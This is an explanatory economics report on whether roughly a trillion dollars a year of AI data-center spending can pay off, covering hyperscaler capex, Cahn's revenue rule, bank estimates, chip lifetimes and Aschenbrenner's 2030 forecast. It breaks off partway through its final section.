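# AI Automating a Large Share of the World Economy by 2030: What Trillion-Dollar Hardware Spending Assumes

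## The spending, and what "automating a large share of the economy" can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) models run on specialized chips in large data centers, and companies now spend about a trillion dollars a year building and equipping them. Few countries produce that much in a year. Most of the money comes from five American firms: Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The industry calls them hyperscalers because they own the largest data centers. They use part of the computing capacity, or compute, for their own products and rent out the rest, much of it to the laboratories that develop AI models. For this spending to pay off, AI would have to do a lot of work that people now do, or make things that nobody makes yet. Economists, investors and AI researchers disagree widely about how much of this AI would have to do, and whether it could happen by 2030.

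### What companies are spending

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on assets it will use for years, such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected the capex of the five hyperscalers from company filings, earnings calls and their own estimates, in billions of dollars:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
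|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

Spending was flat in 2023, so all the growth came from 2024 onward. The 2027 figures, in the last column, are the least certain because no firm had issued formal guidance for that year. Wachter and Wachter instead estimated each figure from signs of contracted demand. For Microsoft, the main sign was the value of leases it had signed but not yet begun, which rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026.

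Company guidance has since risen. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, a running tally of earnings calls, adds up the October guidance of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta to $720–740 billion for 2026, compared with $690 billion for the same four in the table. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Amazon and Alphabet told investors to expect a clear increase in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to spend a trillion dollars that year. Microsoft trimmed its 2026 figure slightly, to about $170 billion, because suppliers delivered late. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

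Forecasts diverge after 2027. According to S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), the five firms spent $1.1 trillion over the past five years, and the consensus among brokerage analysts is that they will spend another $5.3 trillion by 2030. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows yearly spending rising steeply to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then leveling off, with $1.2 trillion in 2030. But Wachter and Wachter quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as forecasting "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029" for the whole industry. The plateau is somewhat doubtful, since forecasters have had to keep raising their numbers. In May, the market research firm TrendForce forecast in *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) that nine companies, the five hyperscalers and four Chinese firms, would spend $830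 billion in 2026. It later raised that forecast to $957 billion and projected more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

Some of this growth comes from higher prices for parts. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory chips have become so expensive that they make up 47 percent of large cloud companies' capex in 2026 and will make up 68 percent in 2027. The 2027 figure is hard to reconcile with Alphabet's accounts, in which all servers and networking equipment together took about 65 percent of infrastructure spending in the third quarter. Even if memory's share were only 47 percent, doubling spending would buy much less than twice the compute.

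### Why the counts differ

The hyperscaler total includes Amazon's spending on warehouses and what all of these firms build abroad. It leaves out every Asian company and smaller American owners of data centers, such as xAI and CoreWeave. Wachter and Wachter put the capex of five such American firms at $38 billion in 2025. The total therefore doesn't measure AI spending in either the United States or the world, though people quote it as both.

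Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) tries to correct for all of this. It starts with the hyperscalers' capex and subtracts the 2022 level, on the reasoning that nearly all the growth since then has gone to AI. It then adds spending by private and foreign companies, and leaves out finance leases where possible because they can cause the same server to be counted twice. The resulting estimate for 2026 is about $1 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States. The popular count, analysts' consensus forecast of hyperscaler capex, was $794 billion at the time, about $200 billion below the worldwide estimate and $200 billion above the U.S. one. Two cross-checks, one using the profits of companies exposed to the AI buildout and the other using government and trade statistics, gave similar totals, though Goldman Sachs concedes that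 some of the assumptions are hard to verify.

The same confusion affects shares of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Wachter and Wachter divide the five firms' $755 billion by US GDP and get 2.4 percent, but warn that this compares worldwide spending with the GDP of one country. Isabel Juniewicz of the research institute Epoch AI counted only investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking, and found 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Timing explains part of the gap, since Fitzgerald's totals imply that the four biggest spenders spent roughly $130 billion in the first quarter, well under two-thirds of what they spent in the third. Goldman Sachs puts US investment over the full year at 1.8 percent of GDP, rising to 2.8 percent in 2028.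 Earlier buildouts of general-purpose technologies peaked at 2 to 5 percent, so by this measure the boom is large but has precedents.

### World output and the world's wage bill

The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April, projects world output of $126.3 trillion for 2026 and $158.4 trillion for 2031. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) reports that the IMF's October outlook raised the 2026 figure to more than $128 trillion, including $32.6 trillion for the United States. A trillion dollars of AI investment is therefore a little under 1 percent of world output. The IMF's April projections do not include an AI-driven takeoff. They put world growth, after inflation and at market exchange rates, at 2.6 percent in 2026 and 2.4 percent in 2031. Economists who study AI reserve the term "explosive growth" for rates above 30 percent a year.

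For automation, the more telling comparison is with what the world pays its workers. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts this at "on the order of $50T" a year. This round figure may be low. Workers in the United States receive about 60 percent of national income (the labor share), and the same share of world output would be about $77 trillion. Part of the difference may be the earnings of farmers, shopkeepers and other self-employed people, which statistics on employees' pay leave out. At $50 trillion, a tenth of the world's paid work is worth $5 trillion a year. A tenth of paid work in the United States is worth about $2 trillion a year, or 6 percent of US GDP.

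### Three meanings of automation

Economists who study automation usually divide the economy into tasks instead of jobs, because a machine can take over some of a job's tasks while the worker keeps the others. They weight each task by what employers pay for it, so an hour of surgery counts for more than an hour of filing. A group of tasks' share of the total pay for all tasks is called its task share.

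"AI automates 30 percent of the economy" can mean that AI is able to do tasks that make up 30 percent of the economy (the automatable share), that it actually does those tasks (the automated share), or that the AI sector produces 30 percent of GDP (the AI share of output). These three shares can differ widely.

Suppose a country's translators earn a total of $100 million a year: $60 million for drafting translations, $25 million for checking drafts against the original, and $15 million for dealing with clients. Then a company releases an AI model that drafts as well as they do. The automatable share of the occupation is now 60 percent, even if nobody buys the model. But the clients who account for half of the drafting work, including law firms and hospitals, refuse to let confidential documents leave the building. AI does the other half, so the automated share is 30 percent.

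The AI share of output depends on the price. If several AI companies compete and sell the drafting for $1 million, then, leaving aside offices and profits, the translation business consists of $70 million in human pay and $1 million in AI revenue, and the AI share is 1.4 percent. If one company owned the only good model, it could charge just under the old wage and collect almost $30 million for the same work. So automation could be widespread while the owners of the data centers lose money. This is plausible because the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to researchers at Epoch AI. AI companies could also earn a great deal without taking over any existing task, by producing things no human ever produced, such as subtitles for millions of home videos.

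Writers do not always make clear which meaning they intend. Potlogea and Ho describe very fast growth once AI has "automated" 30 percent of tasks, and explain in a footnote that they mean tasks AI is capable of doing. Tests of AI agents on real freelance projects also provide evidence about the automatable share, while surveys of AI use in offices provide evidence about the automated share.

### Bottlenecks and substitution

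Back at the translation agency, AI now produces ten times as many drafts, but the people who check them work no faster. How many more finished translations come out? That depends on how well extra drafting can make up for scarce checking, and economists express this with a number called the elasticity of substitution. A common formula for two tasks of equal importance is

output = (½ · D^ρ + ½ · C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity,

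with D for the amount of drafting and C for the amount of checking. If both start at 1, output is 1. The table has the results when drafting rises and checking stays where it was. (The rows for 1 and 0 are limits that the formula approaches.)

| Elasticity | Output with ten times the drafting | Output with unlimited drafting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
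| 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the elasticity is below 1, more AI drafting can raise output only up to a ceiling. Checking is then a bottleneck, meaning work that AI cannot yet do and that limits the gain from the work it can do. The bottleneck also changes how revenue is divided. At an elasticity of 0.5, if each task earns what it adds to output, a tenfold rise in drafting cuts drafting's share of revenue from 50 percent to about 9 percent. Most of the rest goes to the checkers, who are now the scarce input. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who used the idea to explain why live music and teaching become more expensive as manufactured goods become cheaper.

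Much of the disagreement over AI and growth is about this elasticity and how many bottlenecks there are. A low elasticity hurts data center owners even if AI keeps improving, because what they sell becomes abundant. The harm is smaller if AI soon learns to check translations too.

### What the hardware costs to own

Accountants spread the price of a server over its useful life, and the yearly loss of value is called depreciation. Alphabet assumes a life of six years for servers and networking equipment and between seven and forty for data centers, according to company remarks that Fitzgerald quotes. The owner also wants a return on the money invested. Economists call the sum of depreciation and this return the user cost of capital. In Wachter and Wachter's model, firms keep investing until they expect one more dollar of equipment to earn only its user cost.

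If investors want a 10 percent annual return, $100 of servers with a six-year life must bring in about $27 in the first year after electricity and staff costs ($17 for depreciation and $10 for the return). If better chips make those servers worthless after three years, the figure is $43. The revenue needed therefore depends heavily on how long the servers are assumed to last, which nobody has yet been able to test on the current generation of AI chips.

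Another measure, total factor productivity (TFP), is output per unit of labor and capital combined. A firm that doubles its staff, machines and output has gained no TFP. Investment in data centers can likewise raise GDP without raising TFP, if the extra output only covers the cost of the extra capital. Estimates of AI's effect on TFP will therefore usually be smaller than estimates of its effect on GDP, and comparing one economist's TFP estimate with another's GDP estimate makes them seem to disagree more than they do.

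### From spending to work

For the spending to pay off, a company that buys hardware needs revenue that covers the user cost and the running costs, and that revenue must ultimately come from final customers. When an AI laboratory rents servers with its investors' money, the cloud company books a sale, but the laboratory still has to earn that money from customers. So far capex has grown faster than the cash coming in. By Fitzgerald's count, the four largest spenders had $62 billion left after capex over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. S&P Global says the main risk is that companies will turn from their own cash to borrowed money before returns have justified the spending.

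Customers will pay for AI only if it is worth at least its price to them. It may save them wages or let them sell something new. Some AI revenue requires little of either, since better-targeted advertising can win sales from a competitor without adding to world output. But companies can make only so much money by taking customers from each other. For yearly AI revenue to reach the trillions, most of it has to come from the $50 trillion that employers now pay workers, or from new production.

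## How much revenue the hardware must earn: David Cahn's calculation

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, has calculated every year since 2023 how much customers must pay for AI before the hardware behind it pays off. He starts with the chipmaker Nvidia's data-center sales and multiplies twice. His answer has grown from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion.

### Two doublings

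In 2023 Nvidia was on course to sell $50 billion of AI chips a year. Cahn, in *AI's $200B Question*, assumed that owners spend another dollar on energy for each dollar they spend on chips, which brings the total to $100 billion. He also assumed that the businesses using the chips to serve customers earn a 50 percent margin, meaning that costs take half of what customers pay. Customers must then pay $200 billion before one year's chips wear out or become obsolete, which can take several years.

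The later estimates follow the same steps. (From 2024 onward, the first two columns are worked back from Cahn's published result. All figures are in billions of dollars.)

| | Nvidia's yearly data-center sales | Doubled for the rest of the data center | Doubled again for the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| June 2024 | 150 | 300 | 600 |
| June 2025 | 210 | 420 | 840 |
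| July 2026 | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |

In *AI's $1.5T Question*, Cahn (2026) adds up the last column and gets roughly $3 trillion of required revenue since ChatGPT came out. As a cross-check, he doubles the about $750 billion that forecasters expected hyperscalers to spend on data centers in 2026, which again gives $1.5 trillion. The check isn't fully independent, because a good part of the $750 billion goes to Nvidia.

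The meaning of the doublings has changed over the years. In Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question*, from 2024, Cahn added buildings and backup generators to the first doubling and noted that Nvidia used the same ratio. In the 2023 version, the 50 percent margin went entirely to the AI business, leaving no profit for the cloud company. By 2026, the same margin had to cover both companies' profits.

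Revenue of twice the capex is not an extravagant requirement. Suppose $100 of servers last six years and investors want 10 percent a year on the servers' remaining value. Over six years the owner needs $100 to replace the servers and $35 for the investors. Cahn's rule requires $200 of revenue, which leaves $65 for electricity, staff and the profits of the AI companies that rent the servers. Cahn himself expects the Nvidia version of the rule to give too low a figure from now on, because memory has become expensive and more data centers use chips that Nvidia doesn't make, such as Google's.

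As an investor, Cahn has a stake in the answer. His firm, Sequoia, funds startups, which benefit when compute is cheap, and he invites founders to get in touch in his 2023 essay. He is optimistic about AI and pessimistic mainly about the prospects of the people who finance the data centers. That pessimism has been at least premature. He began the 2023 essay by stating that companies were building too many chips and then predicted a glut, but three years later Microsoft still reports more demand than it can serve.

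### From revenue to a share of the world's work

Cahn's figure is the revenue that one year's hardware must earn over its whole life. Employers pay wages every year, so comparing the two requires a yearly revenue figure. If companies spend $1 trillion every year on hardware that lasts five years, each year's purchases must earn $2 trillion over their life, or $400 billion a year. Once five years' worth of hardware is running, it must earn five times that, or $2 trillion a year. As long as spending is steady, yearly required revenue is twice yearly capex, however long the hardware lasts.

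The next table applies this rule to several levels of spending and compares the results with the $50 trillion the world's employers pay their workers. The arithmetic is new, not Cahn's. The $8 trillion is a 2024 forecast for 2030 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the $25 trillion comes from the GATE economic model.

| Capex per year | Required revenue per year | Share of paid work AI must do if it costs as much as the workers | Share if it costs a third as much |
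|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $2 trillion | 4% | 12% |
| $1.6 trillion | $3.2 trillion | 6% | 19% |
| $3 trillion | $6 trillion | 12% | 36% |
| $8 trillion | $16 trillion | 32% | 96% |
| $25 trillion | $50 trillion | 100% | 300% |

AI priced at a third of wages has to do more work to earn the same revenue, because each dollar of revenue corresponds to three dollars of wages. The equal-cost column shows close to the minimum amount of work AI must do, since an employer who saves nothing has little reason to switch. The price depends on competition among AI companies and could easily fall below a third of wages.

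For today's spending to pay off, AI would have to do between a twenty-fifth and an eighth of the world's paid work. That would be an enormous business, but most people would not call it a large share of the economy. At around $3 trillion a year, the share rises to between an eighth and roughly a third, which starts to count as large. At $8 trillion, AI would have to do a large share of the world's work if the money comes from existing work. Spending $25 trillion could pay off that way only if AI took over every job in the world at full wages. Otherwise, the economy would have to become much bigger first.

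Two things lower these percentages. AI may produce things that nobody paid for before, and it may do existing work so much better or faster that customers pay more than the old wage. With both included, the rule is

automated share = 2 × capex × (1 − n) / (p × wage bill),

where n is the fraction of AI revenue that comes from new output and p is the price of AI's work as a fraction of the wage it replaces. At $1.6 trillion of capex and a price of a third, the share is 19 percent if nothing is new and about 10 percent if half of the revenue comes from new products. If customers gladly paid double the old wage for a legal review that takes a minute instead of a week, p would be 2, and the share would fall to 3 percent even with no new products. The wage bill matters as well. If it is closer to $77 trillion, every percentage in the table shrinks by about a third.

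### PIMCO, Bain and Goldman Sachs

Other firms have made similar calculations and reached very different results. The asset manager PIMCO calculated that $200 billion of servers, costing $350,000 each and running at half capacity, could serve 4.9 billion people a month. At $20 per person per month, the servers would bring in about $1.2 trillion a year, or 4 percent of US GDP. If all of this came out of wages, workers' share of US national income would fall by 4 percentage points. It fell by 5 points between 2000 and 2010, when American companies moved much of their manufacturing abroad.

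PIMCO's comparison is a poor measure of what the hardware must earn. Under Cahn's rule, $200 billion of servers must bring in $400 billion over their lifetime, or somewhat more if buildings are included. PIMCO has them earning three times that, $1.2 trillion, every year, which is closer to what they could earn if paying subscribers used all their capacity. The comparison also sets revenue from customers worldwide against the income of one country. PIMCO doesn't expect wages to supply the whole sum, and concludes that much of AI's value will have to come from new ideas and products.

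Cooter (2026) reports in *$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments* that the consulting firm Bain expects spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5 trillion a year by 2031. Bain assumes that capital spending should be about a quarter of revenue, so it calculates that $6 trillion a year is needed, twice the $3 trillion that Cahn's rule would require. Bain thinks that today's consumer and business markets could supply at most $1.8 trillion of this, and looks to driverless vehicles, robots, AI in search and new drugs for the rest. A year earlier, Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) had put the requirement for 2030 at $2 trillion, with a shortfall of $800 billion.

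Goldman Sachs made the most detailed estimate, in September 2026. It asked what the five hyperscalers and SpaceX must earn on the $1.73 trillion of AI hardware and buildings they are buying in 2026 and 2027 if they want a return of 15 percent. Two articles on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn give the steps. With the inputs that Zhao, in *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*, lists, a year's bill looks like this:

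| | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Depreciation of chips, servers and networks ($1.21 trillion over 5 years) | 242 |
| Depreciation of sites and buildings ($518 billion over 15 years) | 35 |
| Electricity, staff and upkeep (about 41 gigawatts at $0.84 billion each) | 34 |
| Profit before tax | 164 |
| Required revenue | 475 |

Goldman's total for the three years from 2028 to 2030 is $1.42 trillion. To break even, the owners would need a little over $300 billion a year in revenue. A second Goldman analyst arrived at about the same figure, according to Jiemian's *高盛：美国AI巨头未来需实现3000亿美元年AI收入才能覆盖巨额投资* (2026).

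The 15 percent return is easier to meet than it sounds because, according to Zhang in *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？*, Goldman applies it to the average capex of the two years, $863 billion, rather than the full $1.73 trillion. This is defensible, since the hardware will have lost around half its value by 2029. But an owner who wanted 15 percent a year on everything it had spent would need about $640 billion a year. Goldman also leaves out leases and other off-balance-sheet commitments, which Zhao puts at about $3 trillion across the industry.

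Goldman's $475 billion is the revenue data center owners must take in, while Cahn's figure measures how much final customers must pay. Cahn's rule gives $3.5 trillion for the same purchases, or about $690 billion a year over five years. The two estimates agree if AI companies spend about 70 cents of each dollar they earn on compute, so they differ less than the headline numbers suggest. According to Zhao, Peter Berezin of BCA Research thinks data centers might need far more, as much as $10 trillion a year in AI revenue, if spending on them stays at its current level.

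### How long the chips last

Depreciation of the computing equipment is the largest cost in Goldman's calculation, and it depends on a guess that chips and servers last five years. If they last three years, depreciation rises from $242 billion to $404 billion, and required revenue rises from $475 billion to about $640 billion. If they last seven years, required revenue is about $405 billion.

The assumed life of a chip matters more over a longer period. In *Tracking Trillions*, a study from the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, Lee and Greenbaum (2026) project that companies worldwide will spend $7.6 trillion on AI chips, data centers and power from 2026 to 2031. Yearly spending would rise from $765 billion to $1.6 trillion. Lee and Greenbaum call chip life their most influential assumption and test values from three to seven years.

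A rough calculation shows why. If 70 percent of the $7.6 trillion goes to computing equipment, as in Goldman's September estimate, companies will have bought $5.3 trillion of it by the end of 2031. The table gives the cost of keeping that much equipment in service and applies Cahn's doubling to that cost. It excludes buildings and power plants, which last for decades.

| Life of the equipment | Replacement per year | Required revenue per year | Share of the $50 trillion wage bill |
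|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1.8 trillion | $3.5 trillion | 7% (21% if AI costs a third as much) |
| 5 years | $1.1 trillion | $2.1 trillion | 4% (13%) |
| 7 years | $0.8 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 3% (9%) |

If chips last three years instead of seven, AI must do more than twice as much of the world's work to keep the same amount of hardware running.

In 2024 Cahn expected AI chips to have short useful lives. Nvidia's next chip would be 2.5 times as good for 25 percent more money, so he expected the older H100 to lose value faster than buyers thought. Two years later, Lee and Greenbaum find that renters still pay enough for the H100, and even for the older A100, to suggest a useful life of at least five or six years. They add that this may only reflect the current shortage, since customers who can't get new chips will pay well for old ones. According to Zhang, Amazon told investors that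 its servers and networking equipment break even after about three years and last five or six. If that is right, Amazon would only about break even on equipment that lasted three years.

### What AI companies earn now

The two largest AI laboratories together take in about $118 billion a year at their current pace. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the documents for its stock market listing reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Four such quarters would total $68 billion. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ended November with annualized revenue of $50 billion. This figure is less certain because OpenAI calculates it partly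 by projecting how much customers will use its products.

Growth has slowed at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue rose 144 percent from the first quarter to the second, then 47 percent from the second to the third. At 47 percent a quarter, it would still more than quadruple in a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about the same in November as in September, and 20 percent below what the company had hoped for. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the last quarter.

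The cloud companies' cloud revenue is growing by more than 45 percent a year, and Zhao reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold $1.69 trillion of signed contracts that they have yet to fulfill. Adding these companies' sales to the $118 billion would count much of the same money twice. In 2025 customers paid OpenAI $13.07 billion. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion, and close to half of that went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Microsoft therefore received more from OpenAI than OpenAI received from all its customers, so adding the two companies' AI sales together gives more than double what final customers paid.

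Double counting can also happen in the other direction. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the cloud companies may count some of those sales too. The signed contracts are also imperfect evidence of demand, because many are with a few AI laboratories that can pay only if their customers or investors keep supplying money.

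The $118 billion leaves out income from the AI products that Google, Microsoft, the Chinese companies and many startups sell. A common objection to Cahn's method is that the hyperscalers also use a lot of the hardware themselves. Most of what Meta earns from AI, for instance, will show up as advertising revenue. When Google puts AI into its search engine to keep users from leaving, the hardware protects income Google already had, without any new customer having to pay or AI having to take over anyone's job.

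This objection weakens the link between spending and automation, but only up to a point, because advertising budgets cannot grow by trillions of dollars unless advertisers' sales do too. As the hyperscalers spend more, their older businesses can cover a smaller share of the spending.

Critics also object that comparing this year's capex with this year's revenue is unfair because the spending is for growth. They are right about the arithmetic, since the rule that yearly revenue must be twice yearly capex holds only when spending is steady. If capex doubles every year and hardware lasts five years, most of the hardware is new and has years left to earn revenue, so the required yearly revenue is only about 0.8 times the latest year's capex. Cahn's $3 trillion, spread over five years, comes to about $630 billion a year.

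By that fairer test, Anthropic and OpenAI together earn nearly a fifth of the revenue needed, and the whole industry earns more. The remaining gap is large, though another year as good as Anthropic's last would close much of it. But the fairer test lowers the requirement only while spending keeps growing. If capex leveled off at $1 trillion a year, the revenue needed each year would rise to $2 trillion within five years, as larger purchases replaced the smaller ones of earlier years in the calculation.

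$118 billion is about 0.2 percent of the world's wage bill. If AI does the work for a third of the wage, that sum pays for work that now makes up 0.7 percent of the wage bill.

### Paying for compute before the revenue arrives

Data centers take a year or more to build, so a laboratory has to order compute for customers it does not have yet. In 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei explained how this can bankrupt a company that is right about AI but expects the revenue too soon. Suppose a laboratory earns $50 billion this year, expects $150 billion next year, and signs contracts for $105 billion of compute, or 70 percent of the expected revenue. If the customers come on time, it has $45 billion left for everything else. If they come a year late, it still earns $50 billion but owes $105 billion.

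Fast expected growth makes the delay dangerous. If a company commits a fraction s of next year's expected revenue, expects revenue to multiply by g, and the growth comes a year late, it will owe s × g times its actual revenue. The laboratory would owe 0.7 × 3, or 2.1 times its revenue. A supermarket chain that committed the same 70 percent but expected growth of 5 percent would owe 0.74 times its revenue and could get through the year.

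The cautious alternative is to order less, which Amodei has tended to favor. In a December 2025 interview quoted by Fortune (2026), he said, "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center." But caution also proved expensive. Demand exceeded what Anthropic's long-term contracts covered, so it bought extra compute at short notice, which the company says costs significantly more. Largely for this reason, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

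Anthropic has since moved toward the other risk. Its listing documents disclose about $895 billion of spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The payments are spread over years, and the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could survive a short delay. But it can meet those commitments comfortably only if it becomes several times larger.

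This dilemma applies to Amodei's forecast that the industry will spend multiple trillions of dollars a year before 2030, because companies must decide on much of that spending before they know what customers will pay. Steady spending of $3 trillion a year would require $6 trillion of annual revenue, about 50 times what Anthropic and OpenAI now earn together.

### Falling prices

Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. If customers kept buying the same amount of AI at the same level of performance, a service that brought in $13 billion this year would bring in $1 billion next year, and the data centers would never earn back their cost.

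So far customers have not behaved that way. They move on to better models, which cost more, and they use them more. Anthropic put the effect of price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters at about $600 million, much less than the $5.4 billion increase in its revenue. Costs also fall along with prices, in large part because better software and smaller models let the same chips serve more customers. The owner of a data center is no worse off if the price of an answer halves and the chips produce twice as many answers, provided customers buy the additional ones.

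Usage will therefore have to grow very fast. Goldman Sachs forecasts that customers will use 120 quadrillion tokens a month in 2030, 24 times as many as in 2026. (A token is a piece of text, often a short word, and AI companies usually charge by the token.) Steady capex of $1 trillion requires revenue of $2 trillion a year, so at that volume the industry would need to earn about $1.40 per million tokens. Today, the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI alone, divided by all the tokens that everyone uses, comes to about $2 per million. The true average is higher, since other companies earn money from tokens too, but it still leaves much less room for price cuts than a 13-fold fall each year would suggest. The average price of a token can fall by perhaps half over four years. Because the price of any particular level of skill is falling much faster, the average will stay high enough only if customers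 keep wanting the newest and most expensive models.

The hardware's revenue also depends heavily on whether its owners can keep prices up. Many readers of Cahn's first essay compared chips to railroads, arguing that demand would follow once the infrastructure was built. Cahn answered that the owner of the tracks between two cities has a near-monopoly, while anyone with money can open another data center. Businesses with high fixed costs and low running costs, such as airlines, tend to compete prices down until little profit remains.

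Rental prices are still far above that point. Zhao reports that Morgan Stanley assumes $22.9 billion a year for each gigawatt of rented chips, about twice the $11.6 billion that Goldman's 15 percent return requires. The three big cloud companies have raised some prices this year, according to Zhang, though Zhao sees signs of downward pressure. But Goldman expects companies to add about 112 gigawatts of capacity from 2026 to 2028, and renting all of it at Morgan Stanley's price would cost $2.6 trillion a year. If renters can't pay that much, prices will have to fall, though they can fall by about half before owners miss Goldman's target.

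## Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast of $8 trillion a year by 2030, and whether it could be built

In June 2024 companies were spending perhaps $150 billion a year on AI. That month Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI until that spring, forecast in his essay *Situational Awareness* that spending would reach $500 billion a year by 2026 and $8 trillion by 2030. His 2026 forecast seemed extravagant at the time but turned out to be too low. Most analysts still expect far less than $8 trillion a year by 2030.

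### The forecast

The numbers come from a chapter called *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. A cluster is a group of chips that work together to train one model. The computing power used for the largest models had been growing about tenfold every two years, and Aschenbrenner extended that trend to 2030. He guessed that total AI investment would grow more slowly, doubling every year.

| | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
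|---|---|---|---|---|
| World AI investment in the year | $150 billion | $500 billion | $2 trillion | $8 trillion |
| AI chips shipped, in H100 equivalents | 5–10 million | tens of millions | about 100 million | many hundreds of millions |
| AI's share of TSMC's 2024 advanced capacity | 5–10% | 25% | 100% | 400% |
| Power for all AI, relative to US electricity production | 1–2% | 5% | 20% | 100% |
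| Cost of the largest cluster | billions | tens of billions | hundreds of billions | over $1 trillion |
| Power of the largest cluster | 0.1 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt | 10 gigawatts | 100 gigawatts |

(The H100 was Nvidia's leading chip in 2024, and TSMC is the Taiwanese company that manufactures most AI chips. The power row covers AI worldwide and uses US production only as a yardstick.)

Aschenbrenner describes these numbers as rough estimates. He thinks a cluster costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The trillion-dollar cluster is for whatever comes after AGI, or for AGI itself if it proves harder than he expects.

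Others also expected very large spending on AI. The chipmaker AMD was forecasting a $400 billion market for AI chips in 2027, which Aschenbrenner took to imply more than $700 billion of total AI spending. In early 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was reportedly seeking up to $7 trillion to build computing capacity. Many people mocked the figure, though Aschenbrenner thought it seemed less crazy beside his own. But Altman's $7 trillion was for a whole project, not for a single year like Aschenbrenner's $8 trillion. OpenAI's actual building program, Stargate, is planned at $500 billion. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts it at 0.3 gigawatts in operation in April 2026 and more than 9 gigawatts by 2029.

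### Why anyone would spend that much

Aschenbrenner expected companies to keep spending because their AI revenue would grow. OpenAI's annualized revenue had doubled from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. If AI revenue kept doubling every six months, a company with $10 billion a year in early 2025 would reach about $100 billion a year in mid-2026. He chose $100 billion at a single large technology company as the milestone because he expected AI to be a major part of that company's business by then, and its rivals to do all they could to catch up.

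To show that this was possible, he pointed to Microsoft Office's 350 million paid subscribers. If a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, Microsoft would collect $140 billion a year. To be worth the price, the add-on would only have to save an average office worker a few hours a month.

He also argued that investment on this scale has precedents. British railway companies invested about 40 percent of a year's GDP between 1841 and 1850, and telecommunications companies invested nearly $1 trillion in today's money between 1996 and 2001. Both figures are about right, but railway investment was much larger relative to the economy. It averaged 4 percent of GDP a year over the decade and peaked at roughly 7 percent in 1847. Telecommunications investment averaged about $170 billion a year in today's money, or 1 percent of US GDP at the time.

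Both booms ruined many of their investors. British railway shares roughly doubled in the two years before their peak in 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. WorldCom and Global Crossing, which owned two of the largest fiber-optic networks, went bankrupt in 2002, and their shareholders lost nearly everything. The public still benefited, because the tracks and cables stayed in use. These precedents support the claim that companies will build a great deal before they know whether it will be profitable, but they also show how risky it is to finance that construction.

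They also fall well short of $8 trillion. Aschenbrenner used them to defend $1 trillion a year by 2027, which he put at 3 percent of GDP. On the IMF's projections, $8 trillion would be about 5 percent of world output in 2030, or around a fifth of US GDP if American companies paid for all of it. Of his comparisons, only government borrowing in the world wars and China's total investment are on that scale, and the Chinese figure, at more than 40 percent of the country's GDP, includes all spending on new housing, roads and factories.

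### What the $8 trillion depends on

The forecast assumes that the compute used for AI keeps growing at its past rate, that AI can replace remote workers by about 2027, and that customers will pay for this.

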